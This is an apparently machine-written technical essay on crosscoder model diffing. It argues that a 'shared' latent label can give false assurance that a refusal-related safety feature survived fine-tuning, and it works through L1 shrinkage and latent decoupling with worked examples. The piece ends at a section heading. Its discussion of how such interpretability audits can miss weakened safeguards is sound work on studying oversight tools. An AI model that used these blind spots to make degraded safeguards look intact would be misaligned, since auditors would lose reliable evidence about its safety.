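# Shared crosscoder latents as false evidence that a safety feature was preserved

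## How a crosscoder labels a latent as shared or exclusive

A crosscoder is a tool for studying what happens inside neural networks, a field called interpretability. Researchers train it on the internal activity of two models at once, usually a language model before and after fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a purpose, such as holding conversations or refusing harmful requests). The crosscoder learns a dictionary of concepts, whose entries are called latents. Each latent has a score, and researchers call the latent shared if they infer from its score that both models use the concept, and exclusive if they infer that only one does.

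The "shared" label measures only the lengths of two vectors, which may not be enough to show that a safety feature was preserved. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on medical text and wants to know whether the new model still recognises harmful requests. If the dictionary contains a shared latent for harmful requests, the company could easily conclude that fine-tuning left this piece of the safety training alone. Most of the experiments so far have tested the "exclusive" label instead. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined the labels in detail on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, but they acknowledge that they concentrated on latents exclusive to the chat model and left the shared ones relatively unexplored. Much of any conclusion about shared latents therefore has to rest on inference.

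### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers for each token, called its activation. In a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Most crosscoders that compare two models use the residual stream near the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, this is layer 13 of 26, where each token's activation has 2,304 numbers.

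Each of those numbers rarely means anything on its own. The working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the concept is present to the extent that the activation points that way. Models also seem to represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because the directions overlap, which does little harm as long as each concept appears on only a few tokens.

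A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to undo the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, one per latent, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each nonzero latent. The network is trained to rebuild activations accurately from few active latents. Researchers have used this method to extract millions of features from language models, according to *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

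The autoencoder learns its latents without being given a list of concepts. Someone names a latent afterwards by reading the passages on which it activates and guessing what they have in common. Minder and colleagues used another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, for part of this work. A name such as "the latent for harmful requests" is therefore an interpretation made before anyone compares two models.

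### Comparing two models with one dictionary

Model diffing is the comparison of two models' internals, named after the "diff" that programmers read to see what changed between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The hope was to review the safety of a new model by looking at how it differs from one already in use. Many older methods for comparing networks measured overall similarity, which doesn't show whether refusal in particular has changed. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, which is some reason to expect few differences between a model and its fine-tuned version.

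A crosscoder uses one dictionary for both models' activations, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model would require matching their entries, which is difficult because two training runs don't produce the same dictionary even when the underlying concepts are the same. Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, raise this difficulty for autoencoders trained on different layers of one model. They first designed the crosscoder to follow concepts across layers, then also applied it across models and presented those results as very preliminary.

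The formulas use the labels "base" and "chat" because the main experiments compared those two models, but "base" can stand for any model before the fine-tuning under study, and "chat" for the model after it. Minder and colleagues also compared Gemma's chat version with Meditron3, a medical model fine-tuned from it. There the chat model, which already refuses some requests, takes the place of the base model. Questions about whether safety training survived later fine-tuning will usually have this form.

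### One activation, two decoder vectors

Both models process the same text. At the chosen layer, token $x$ gives one activation from the base model, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$, and one from the chat model, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)$. Each latent $j$ has an encoder vector for each model, and the encoder adds the evidence from both:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

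ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b_j$ is a constant that sets how large the models' combined contributions must be to activate the latent. If the base model contributes 1, the chat model contributes 4 and $b_j$ is −2, the latent's activation is 3. It is also 3 if the base model contributes 4 and the chat model contributes 1. The value of $f_j(x)$ alone therefore doesn't show which model contributed more.

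The decoder goes the other way, and here each model has its own vectors. With $m$ standing for either base or chat, the reconstruction is a fixed offset $\mathbf{b}^{m}$ plus whatever the active latents add:

$$\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{m} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}$$

If the latent's decoder vectors have length 1.8 for the base model and 2.0 for the chat model, an activation of 3 adds a vector of length 5.4 to the base reconstruction and one of length 6 to the chat reconstruction. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) explain in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that once the crosscoder detects a concept, it has to reconstruct that concept in both models, though it may do so differently in each. For a concept that only the chat model has, the base decoder vector must therefore have length zero, so that the activation adds nothing to the base reconstruction.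 This is why people took a decoder vector of near-zero length as the sign of an exclusive concept.

The base model's reconstruction error is $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} - \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}$, and the chat model's is defined the same way. Both errors can be sizeable. The crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained in the original style, with about a hundred latents active per token, explained roughly 84% of the variance in the base model's activations and 85% in the chat model's on held-out text. No latent captures the remaining 15 or 16%, so nothing in it is labeled as shared or exclusive.

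Training adjusts all the vectors to minimise one quantity, here in the form that Lindsey and colleagues use:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

(Minder and colleagues print it with the errors halved and not squared.) The last term is the L1 penalty, and a crosscoder with this term is an L1 crosscoder. Penalising the number of active latents would be ideal, but a count doesn't change smoothly, so it is awkward to minimise by gradient descent. The penalty adds up the sizes of their activations instead, and the weight $\mu$ sets its strength. It includes the decoder lengths because otherwise training could halve every activation, double every decoder vector, and get the same reconstruction for half the penalty. A later variant,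 the BatchTopK crosscoder, has no such penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text.

### The relative decoder norm

After training, the labels come from a single formula. Minder and colleagues take it from Lindsey and colleagues:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

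The relative decoder norm compares the lengths, or norms, of a latent's decoder vectors in the base and chat models. It is 0 when the chat model's vector has zero length, 1 when the base model's does, and 0.5 when the two lengths are equal.

If a latent's chat vector has length 2.0 and its base vector has length 1.8, the score is ½(1 + 0.2/2.0) = 0.55, and the latent is shared. With the same chat vector, a base vector of length 0.1 gives ½(1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975, which makes the latent chat-only. A base vector of length 1.0 gives ½(1 + 1.0/2.0) = 0.75, which falls in a gap between the bands that Minder and colleagues chose, so the latent has no label.

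The bands are easier to judge as ratios. If $r$ is the length of the shorter vector divided by the length of the longer one, the formula reduces to $1 - r/2$ when the chat vector is longer and $r/2$ when the base vector is longer. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore means that $r$ is at least 0.8, and a score within 0.1 of 0 or 1 means that $r$ is at most 0.2. The counts in the table are for the L1 crosscoder on Gemma, which has 73,728 latents.

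| Label | Relative decoder norm | Shorter vector as a share of the longer | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | at most 20% (chat vector shorter) | 1,437 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | at least 80% | 53,569 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | at most 20% (base vector shorter) | 3,176 |
| None | the gaps between | between 20% and 80% | 15,546 |

The last row is the remainder, about a fifth of the dictionary, and some of these latents may never activate. Even so, a latent can be neither exclusive nor shared, as when its decoder vector is half as long after fine-tuning. If the vector has lost only 15% of its length, the latent still counts as shared.

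The 80% cutoff has no special significance. In a different experiment, on features before and after one component of a single model, Lindsey and colleagues treated scores between 0.3 and 0.7 as "stable" and called the choice arbitrary. Under the formula above, that range would include a latent whose shorter vector is only 60% as long as the other.

The score also depends on the scale of the two models' activations. Minder and colleagues noticed that activations in Gemma's chat model are larger, which shifts the whole distribution of scores to the right. If fine-tuning made every decoder vector for the chat model 25% longer and changed nothing else, every latent that scored 0.5 would move to 0.6, the edge of the shared band.

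Direction doesn't enter into the formula at all. Two decoder vectors of equal length that pointed in opposite directions would score exactly 0.5.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

A crosscoder is mathematically almost the same as an ordinary sparse autoencoder. If you concatenate the two models' activations, so that Gemma's two vectors of 2,304 numbers become one vector of 4,608, and do the same with the encoder and decoder vectors, the encoding and reconstruction are identical. Minder and colleagues use this equivalence to show that the two methods differ only in the penalty. A sparse autoencoder on the concatenated activations would penalize each latent by the length of its single long decoder vector, which is $\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}$ if the two halves have lengths $b$ and $c$. The crosscoder penalizes it by $b + c$ instead.

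The exclusive labels depend on this difference between the penalties. For the earlier latent, with a chat vector of length 2.0 and a base vector of length 0.1, the crosscoder's penalty is 2.1 per unit of activation, and removing the base vector lowers it by 0.1. The stacked penalty is about 2.0025, and removing the base vector lowers it by only 0.0025, a fortieth as much. As the shorter vector shrinks, the summed penalty falls at a constant rate all the way to zero length. The stacked penalty falls at a rate of $b/\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}$, where $b$ and $c$ are the lengths of the base and chat vectors, and this rate approaches zero as $b$ shrinks. A small leftover vector therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty in a stacked autoencoder and tends to stay, while crosscoder training removes it unless it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty.

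The summed and stacked penalties also differ for shared latents. A latent with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2 under the summed version and 1.41 under the stacked one, whereas a latent with one vector of length 2 and one of length 0 has a penalty of 2 under both. Stacking therefore gives shared latents a penalty about 30% lower than exclusive latents with the same total length, and summing removes that difference.

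Lindsey and colleagues summed the vectors' lengths in all their experiments. They note that the length of the combined vector might seem the natural choice, and that it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents. They suggest it may be preferable when nobody needs to find features specific to one layer or model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues state in a follow-up from Anthropic, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that summing the lengths encourages exclusive features, and that computing one length over both models doesn't produce them.

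### The three peaks

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three groups that they called obvious: one near each end of the scale and a far larger one in the middle. This grouping made a cut-off between shared and exclusive features look less arbitrary than it would have if the norms had spread out evenly. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, so about 99% of the dictionary was not exclusive to either. They saw the same three-way split inside a single model, between features present only before one of its components, only after it, and on both sides.

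Kissane and colleagues published an open replication on Gemma 2 2B in the same year, with a smaller dictionary. Minder and colleagues sorted its 16,384 latents into their own bands and counted 14,652 shared, 265 chat-only and 98 base-only, with 1,369 outside all three. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found peaks near 0, 0.5 and 1 in smaller models built like Claude 3 Sonnet, but used stricter cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95 for exclusive features.

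Synthetic data gives some support for reading the histogram's three peaks as three real kinds of concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two imaginary models, with a known number of shared and exclusive factors, and a crosscoder trained on them produced the three peaks. That result leaves open whether the peaks also appear when the groups aren't real. The form of the penalty suggests that at least the outer two could, because any decoder vector that reduces reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty goes to zero.

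The sizes of the outer peaks are also a little suspicious. Anthropic's crosscoders repeatedly had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features on the two sides, while the Gemma replication had almost three times as many on the chat side as on the base side. The symmetry didn't appear in the synthetic models either, where the counts followed the proportions the researchers had set. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed the symmetry to particulars of their models or training setup, not to crosscoders in general. Minder and colleagues called the clean three-way split an artifact of the loss function, after finding that most of the chat-only latents in their own L1 crosscoder represented concepts also present in the base model.

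## What it would mean for a safety feature to be preserved

A company that fine-tunes a chat model has good reason to check whether the model's safeguards survived. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 16 models made by fine-tuning four small open chat models on harmless data such as maths problems, code and medical text. Fifteen of the 16 refused a smaller share of harmful requests than before fine-tuning, with drops of 0.3 to 64.5 percentage points.

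Those figures describe behaviour. Inside the model, a feature can survive in one sense and not in another, so "preserved" needs a definition.

### Five conditions

Take again the chat model that a company fine-tunes on medical text, and its feature for harmful requests. Suppose that the original chat model, the base model in this comparison, represents the concept with a vector $\boldsymbol{\phi}^{\text{base}}$, and that $f^{\text{base}}(x)$ is how strongly the concept is active on text $x$. The fine-tuned model has its own $\boldsymbol{\phi}^{\text{ft}}$ and $f^{\text{ft}}(x)$. These are properties of the models themselves, which a crosscoder's decoder vectors and activations only estimate. The feature is fully preserved if all of the following hold:

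- The concept is present. Some direction in the fine-tuned model's activations still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.
- It has the same direction. The cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite) is close to 1.
- It has similar strength. The two vectors are about equally long, relative to the rest of the activation.
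- It fires on the same inputs. $f^{\text{ft}}(x)$ is close to $f^{\text{base}}(x)$ on the prompts that matter.
- It has the same effect. Later layers use the feature as before, so removing it changes both models' outputs in the same way.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model that helps show how one of these conditions can hold while another fails. It describes the damage when a network forgets an old task while learning a new one as rotation and scaling of feature vectors. Later computation recovers a feature by multiplying the activation by a readout vector $\mathbf{r}$. If no other concept interferes, the result is $f(x)\,\mathbf{r} \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}$.

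Suppose that $\boldsymbol{\phi}^{\text{base}}$ has length 2, that $\mathbf{r}$ has length 1 and points the same way, and that the model refuses whenever the reading exceeds 3. A request for bomb-making instructions activates the feature at 2. The reading is 4, so the model refuses.

Suppose fine-tuning turns the vector by 60 degrees. The concept is still present, and a classifier trained on the new activations would find it easily, but the old readout gives only 2 and the model answers. The old readout also gives 2 if the vector keeps its direction but its length halves.

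The direction and length can also both stay the same while the feature's response to some inputs changes. The bomb request still activates the feature at 4, but a question about untraceable lethal doses, phrased as a doctor might phrase it, has dropped from 2 to 0.5. The model refuses the bomb request but answers the question about lethal doses.

Finally, the feature might fire exactly as before on every prompt while later layers respond to it differently. Fine-tuning could change $\mathbf{r}$, raise the threshold from 3 to 5, or strengthen a competing signal in favour of answering. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a refusal signal survived harmless fine-tuning but a stronger signal for compliance outweighed it.

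A safeguard can fail on some inputs while still working on most. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on generic harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so there were probably only 24 prompts, which would mean that refusals fell from two to none and biased answers rose from 16 to 23. The rise in biased answers is better evidence of a change than the drop in refusals. These results don't identify which internal feature changed, if any did.

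A safeguard can work without meeting all five conditions. If the feature vector and the readout rotate together, the reading stays at 4 and the model refuses as before, although a comparison of directions would show a large change. Safety depends on the feature firing on the right inputs and having the right effect. Its direction and strength are mostly evidence about whether it will.

They are incomplete evidence even when both match perfectly, because other features can get in the way. Masip and colleagues use a measure called allocated capacity, which is 1 when a feature's vector overlaps with no other and falls as the overlap grows:

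$$C_i = \frac{(\boldsymbol{\phi}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}_i)^2}{\sum_j (\boldsymbol{\phi}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\phi}_j)^2}$$

Two feature vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 each have a capacity of 0.8. If fine-tuning doubles the length of one, the capacity of the other drops to 0.5, although its vector hasn't changed. Later layers then get a noisier reading of that second feature. Masip and colleagues point out that later layers can't recover lost capacity, but if a feature keeps its full capacity, realigning the readout can repair a mismatch.

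### From a shared label to a surviving safeguard

Several papers draw conclusions about preservation from crosscoders, but none of those discussed here infers from a shared label that a safeguard survived. Lindsey and colleagues come closest. They compared the decoder vectors of shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model and found that almost all pairs pointed the same way. They took this to suggest that the features represent the same concept and "perform the same function" in both models. Their conclusion rests on the vectors' direction as well as their length. For a few thousand features, however, the correlation was very low or even negative, and they suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

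Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared three small chat models before and after training with six methods that teach a model which answers people prefer. They write that all six methods "preserve a majority of base-model features", but they then sort the shared features into preserved, amplified, attenuated and redirected. They acknowledge that they ran no causal tests.

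Their results show why a high shared fraction isn't enough. KTO and ORPO left the most features shared. On a conversation benchmark, the Llama model scored 6.33 before this training, 6.31 after KTO and 2.12 after ORPO. These scores measure general ability, not safety, but if a model can keep most of its features shared and still get this much worse, it can presumably keep them shared and stop refusing.

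Other papers use more limited wording. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) equates a norm ratio near 0.5 with "shared structure". *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses norms to decide whether a feature is shared, but estimates the feature's effect on the output separately, by setting the feature to zero.

Written out, the step from a shared latent for harmful requests to a surviving safeguard needs four premises:

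1. The latent really stands for the safety concept.
2. The similar lengths of its decoder vectors show that both models represent that concept.
3. Both models represent it on the same inputs.
4. Later layers use it as they did before.

Therefore the safeguard survived.

The relative decoder norm bears directly on only part of the second premise. Similar decoder norms show that both models have something of about the same size when the latent is active, but not that they have the same thing.

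A crosscoder feature can be shared even when its decoder vectors in the two models point in very different directions. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) found this in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, which studied compression, not fine-tuning, in models that answer questions about images. After they removed half the weights from the vision components of BLIP-VQA, 98% of the crosscoder's features were shared, but the average cosine similarity between the paired decoder vectors was 0.10, which is close to a right angle. When they instead stored the weights at lower precision, only 64% of features were shared, with an average similarity of 0.69.

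The version with more shared features also performed worse. Its accuracy on one test of reading text in images fell from 28.5% to 22.7%, compared with 26.7% for the low-precision version, and the order was the same on two other tests. Elluru and colleagues fitted the boundaries of the shared band separately for each comparison and used only 672 examples, so I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages. Removing half the weights also reduced coherent refusals of harmful requests from 39% to 22%, but this was in a different model, for which they report no crosscoder results.

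The first premise depends on how people name latents. A latent that activates on requests for poison might represent harmful intent or only the names of poisons. Medical fine-tuning would probably leave the second kind unchanged, regardless of its effect on refusal. One latent may also cover only part of the safeguard. Minder and colleagues found several refusal-related latents in Gemma, with different triggers.

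A crosscoder's latent activations can't test the third premise, because each latent has a single activation computed from both models together. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence from an experiment they call a crude mock-up, which involved no language model. They generated synthetic features that were active in both models on some inputs and in only one on others. Features that rarely fired in both models at once came out as exclusive to one model. A safety feature that now fires on mostly different prompts might therefore lose its shared label, but a feature that has stopped firing on one kind of request in twenty could easily keep it.

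The Gemma crosscoder reads layer 13 of 26, so half the network comes after the point of comparison, and evidence about the output has to come from elsewhere. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which tests a defence against harmful fine-tuning, measures both the direction of harmfulness in the model's activations and the probability that an answer opens with a refusal. It treats the two as complementary evidence.

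An auditor who is 90% confident in each of the four premises, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 66% confident that all of them hold.

### What a wrong label costs

The errors have different costs depending on which label is wrong:

| Label | The feature is preserved | The feature disappeared, appeared or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Correct. | False shared label: the auditor gets false assurance about a safeguard that may no longer work. |
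| Exclusive | False exclusive label. If base-only, it reports a loss that did not happen. If chat-only, it reports an old feature as new. | Correct if only one model has the concept. If both have it in different forms, the label is wrong but still points to a real change. |

A false base-only label could lead a company to delay a release or repair something that isn't broken. Repairs can also damage a model. One method that Seth and colleagues tried reduced a model's score on a maths test to zero. A false chat-only label leads the company to look for the cause of a problem in the wrong place. For instance, if the fine-tuned model refuses ordinary medical questions, the company might blame its medical data for a feature that the base model already had.

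I think the false shared label is the most dangerous error, mainly because people are less likely to discover it. Researchers use crosscoders to look for differences, so they read the exclusive latents and might notice a mistake there, but few have any reason to read the shared ones. The L1 crosscoder on Gemma had more than eleven shared latents for every exclusive one. If even 1% of the shared labels were false, more than 500 latents would be mislabeled.

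### The case for using the label anyway

Once the crosscoder is trained, labelling a latent takes very little compute, because it means comparing two lengths, with no further runs of either model. This works as well for a million latents as for one. Unlike behavioural tests, it doesn't require anyone to name a concept in advance, which is a real advantage. The generic refusal tests in the credit-risk case showed only a small decline because nobody had written them with lending in mind.

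The "shared" label is also probably right for most latents, at least in implying that their direction hasn't changed. A few thousand poorly aligned features in a dictionary of a million is less than 1%. Lindsey and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely work on its fine-tuned version, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves most representations in place.

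But a low rate of change across the whole dictionary is little reassurance about safety features, which aren't a random sample of it. Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal in nearly all the models that Seth and colleagues tested. Those models are different and the comparison is loose, but a low rate of change is compatible with weaker refusal if refusal depends on a few features that do change, or on later computation that the norms don't measure.

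That makes the "shared" label a reasonable first filter for the thousands of latents that nobody has time to examine. An auditor who can name a safeguard beforehand has much less need for a filter, because the relevant latents are few enough to test individually. The auditor should test the shared ones too.

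## How L1 training labels a shared concept as exclusive

An L1 crosscoder sometimes labels a concept exclusive to one model when both models have it. Minder and colleagues traced these false labels to the L1 penalty, which can cause them in two ways. In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes one model's decoder vector even though that model has the concept, so the concept ends up in that model's reconstruction error. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in both models but uses a separate latent for each, so both latents look exclusive.

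Both errors can make a safeguard that survived look as if it had disappeared. Neither directly causes a latent to be wrongly labeled as shared, but complete shrinkage can hide small changes, which leaves an auditor with only shared latents to examine.

### Complete shrinkage

Take a single concept and ignore everything else in the activations. When the concept is present, it adds a vector of length $a_{\text{base}}$ to the base model's activation and one of length $a_{\text{chat}}$ to the chat model's. Suppose that one latent fires with activation 1 on exactly those tokens, and that its decoder vectors already point in the right directions. Training then only has to choose their lengths, $\ell_{\text{base}}$ and $\ell_{\text{chat}}$. (Fixing the activation at 1 makes no difference, because the reconstruction and the penalty both depend only on activation times length.) On each token where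 the concept is present, the loss is

$$(a_{\text{base}} - \ell_{\text{base}})^2 + (a_{\text{chat}} - \ell_{\text{chat}})^2 + \mu\,(\ell_{\text{base}} + \ell_{\text{chat}})$$

No term contains both lengths, so training can choose each one separately. For model $m$, the derivative of the loss is $-2(a_m - \ell_m) + \mu$, which is zero at $\ell_m = a_m - \mu/2$. If $a_m$ is smaller than $\mu/2$, that solution would be a negative length. Any positive length then costs more in penalty than it saves in error, so the best choice is zero:

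$$\ell_m = \max\left(0,\; a_m - \frac{\mu}{2}\right)$$

The penalty therefore shortens each vector by $\mu/2$, however long it would otherwise have been. This slightly distorts a strong concept but completely removes a weak one.

The table applies the formula to made-up strengths with $\mu = 0.3$, so each vector loses 0.15. The third column gives the relative decoder norm the latent would have if the decoder lengths matched the true strengths.

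| Strength in chat model | Strength in base model | Score from true strengths | Decoder lengths after training (chat, base) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.93 (chat-only) | 0.85, 0 | 1.0 (chat-only) |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 (no label) | 0.85, 0.10 | 0.94 (chat-only) |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 (shared) | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.62 (no label) |
| 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.58 (shared) | 0.03, 0 | 1.0 (chat-only) |

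In the first row, the base model has the concept at 15% of the chat model's strength, but the trained crosscoder does not represent it on the base side. The latent would have been labeled chat-only anyway, because the band allows the shorter vector to be up to 20% of the longer one's length. In the second row, the base model has the concept at 25% of the chat model's strength, which is outside the band, but the penalty makes the latent chat-only. In the last row, the most extreme case, the concept is weak in both models, at almost equal strength, yet it gets the highest possible score.

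A concept can also look absent from the base model when the base model represents it strongly but rarely. If the concept's strength in the base model varies from token to token, the best length for the base model's decoder vector is the concept's average strength over the tokens where the latent fires, minus $\mu/2$. Suppose the base model represents the concept at full strength but on only 15% of those tokens. The average is again 0.15, so the decoder vector again shrinks to zero.

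### Evidence for shrinkage

Statisticians know this effect from the Lasso, a regression method whose L1 penalty shrinks all the coefficients and sets some to zero. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) derives the same result for ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who designed the Gated SAE as an alternative, also list shrinkage among the biases the L1 penalty introduces.

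*Addressing Feature Suppression* is more useful here because it tests the formula, using autoencoders on Pythia-70m, a very small open language model. In all but the last layer, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. Stronger features lost a smaller share of their length, as the formula predicts. But in the layer that the experiment examined most closely, features that fired more often were more suppressed, with a correlation of 0.79 between the logarithm of frequency and the correction needed. The formula predicts that frequency shouldn't matter, because the error and the penalty both arise only on tokens where the feature is active.

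Minder and colleagues saw something similar in their L1 crosscoder on Gemma, where their measure of shrinkage had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often a chat-only latent fired. So the one-concept formula explains why vectors shrink, but it omits interactions between latents that evidently affect the amount of shrinkage.

Shrinkage can be large. For some chat-only latents in the Gemma crosscoder, the base model's reconstruction error contained the concept at up to about half the level measured in the chat model, so the base model also represented the concept.

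### Why shrinkage rarely creates a false shared label

Subtracting the same amount from two unequal lengths makes the shorter one a smaller share of the longer one. If the true strengths are $a$ and $A$, with $a$ the smaller, and the penalty removes $s$ from each, then

$$\frac{a - s}{A - s} < \frac{a}{A} \quad \text{for } 0 < s < a < A$$

The relative decoder norm therefore moves away from 0.5, toward the nearer end of the scale. It stays at 0.5 only if the two strengths are equal. If both strengths are below $\mu/2$, the latent disappears and gets no label.

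This is mildly reassuring about shared latents. In the one-concept case, if a latent's shorter decoder vector is at least 80% as long as the other, the true strengths of its concept in the two models must be at least that close. The shared label is therefore conservative, but only about strength.

Shrinkage can hide a change in the model by removing it from the dictionary. Suppose that medical fine-tuning leaves the feature for harmful requests unchanged but adds a small component that marks the user as a clinician and makes the model more willing to answer. If this component has strength 0.1 in the fine-tuned model and zero in the original, and $\mu$ is again 0.3, the best decoder length is zero for both models. The loss therefore doesn't favor learning a latent for the component, so the component becomes part of the fine-tuned model's reconstruction error. The latent for harmful requests,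 with strength 1 in both models, gets two vectors of length 0.85 and a score of exactly 0.5. An auditor reading the dictionary would find a shared safety latent and no sign of any change.

A component that small can still matter, because the penalty depends only on the length of a vector in the activations, and later layers can respond strongly to a short vector. The reconstruction error does contain information relevant to behaviour. Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between Gemma's base and chat models was accounted for by the chat model's reconstruction and how much by its error. Over whole responses, the error accounted for slightly more. They found this for the BatchTopK crosscoder too, so shrinkage can't be the only reason the error contains this information, but it is still a good reason not to conclude that a model is unchanged because its dictionary is.

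### Latent decoupling

Shrinkage depends on a difference in strength. A concept that is equally strong in both models can still get an exclusive label if the models use it on partly different text.

Suppose that an original chat model and its medical fine-tune both represent harmful requests with the same vector $\mathbf{d}$, of length $D$. Both models' features fire on requests for bomb-making instructions. Only the original model's feature fires on questions about lethal doses phrased the way a doctor might phrase them, and only the fine-tuned model's feature fires on requests for prescription drugs without a prescription. Each model's firing then has a common part and a part of its own:

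$$f^{\text{base}}(x) = f_{\text{both}}(x) + f_{\text{base only}}(x)$$

$$f^{\text{ft}}(x) = f_{\text{both}}(x) + f_{\text{ft only}}(x)$$

Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three latents: a shared latent for the bomb requests, a base-only latent for the questions about doses, and a fine-tuned-only latent for the drug requests. Someone would need to read all three to see both that the concept had survived and where its use had changed, because the shared latent alone would show only the unchanged part.

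The crosscoder can get the same result with two latents. One is base-only and fires whenever the original model uses the concept, and the other is exclusive to the fine-tuned model and fires whenever that model uses it. Both models use the concept on bomb requests, so both latents fire. The concept has no shared latent, even though the two models represent it identically. The table shows the penalty, omitting the constant $\mu$, for a concept activation of 3 and $D = 1$.

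| Request | Active latents with three | Penalty | Active latents with two | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb instructions | Shared | 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 | Base-only and fine-tuned-only | 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 |
| Lethal doses | Base-only | 3 | Base-only | 3 |
| Drugs without a prescription | Fine-tuned-only | 3 | Fine-tuned-only | 3 |

The equality holds in general. Both arrangements add $(f_{\text{both}} + f_{\text{base only}})\,\mathbf{d}$ to the original model's reconstruction and $(f_{\text{both}} + f_{\text{ft only}})\,\mathbf{d}$ to the fine-tuned model's, so their reconstruction errors are the same. With three latents, the penalty is

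$$\mu\left(2D f_{\text{both}} + D f_{\text{base only}} + D f_{\text{ft only}}\right)$$

and with two it is

$$\mu\left(D\,(f_{\text{both}} + f_{\text{base only}}) + D\,(f_{\text{both}} + f_{\text{ft only}})\right)$$

Multiplying out the second expression gives the first, because the penalty adds the two decoder lengths. The two expressions are equal on every token, so the total loss is also equal, and nothing in the L1 objective favours the arrangement a human reader would want.

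The equality also holds when the vectors differ between the two models. Minder and colleagues show this for the simplest case, in which the concept fires on exactly the same tokens in both. A single shared latent with decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}$ has the same loss as two exclusive latents that each take one of those vectors, whatever their lengths and directions.

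### When decoupling is likely

A tie in the loss doesn't show which arrangement training will reach. The limited size of the dictionary probably has some influence, since every latent saved on one concept is available for another. The numbers of latents are:

| Where the concept fires | Latents if the common part is shared | Latents if each model has its own |
|---|---|---|
| On the same tokens in both models | 1 | 2 |
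| On some extra tokens in one model | 2 | 2 |
| On some extra tokens in each model | 3 | 2 |

The shared arrangement needs fewer latents if fine-tuning doesn't change when a concept fires, but the decoupled arrangement needs fewer if each model uses the concept on some inputs where the other doesn't. Decoupling should therefore be most common for concepts that fine-tuning redirected to new inputs, and safety training is a likely source of such concepts. This is an inference from counting latents, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

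A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active latents, which favors one shared latent over two exclusive ones on the tokens that the models have in common. *Delta-Crosscoder* gives shrinkage and decoupling as its reasons for using BatchTopK.

### Twin latents in Gemma

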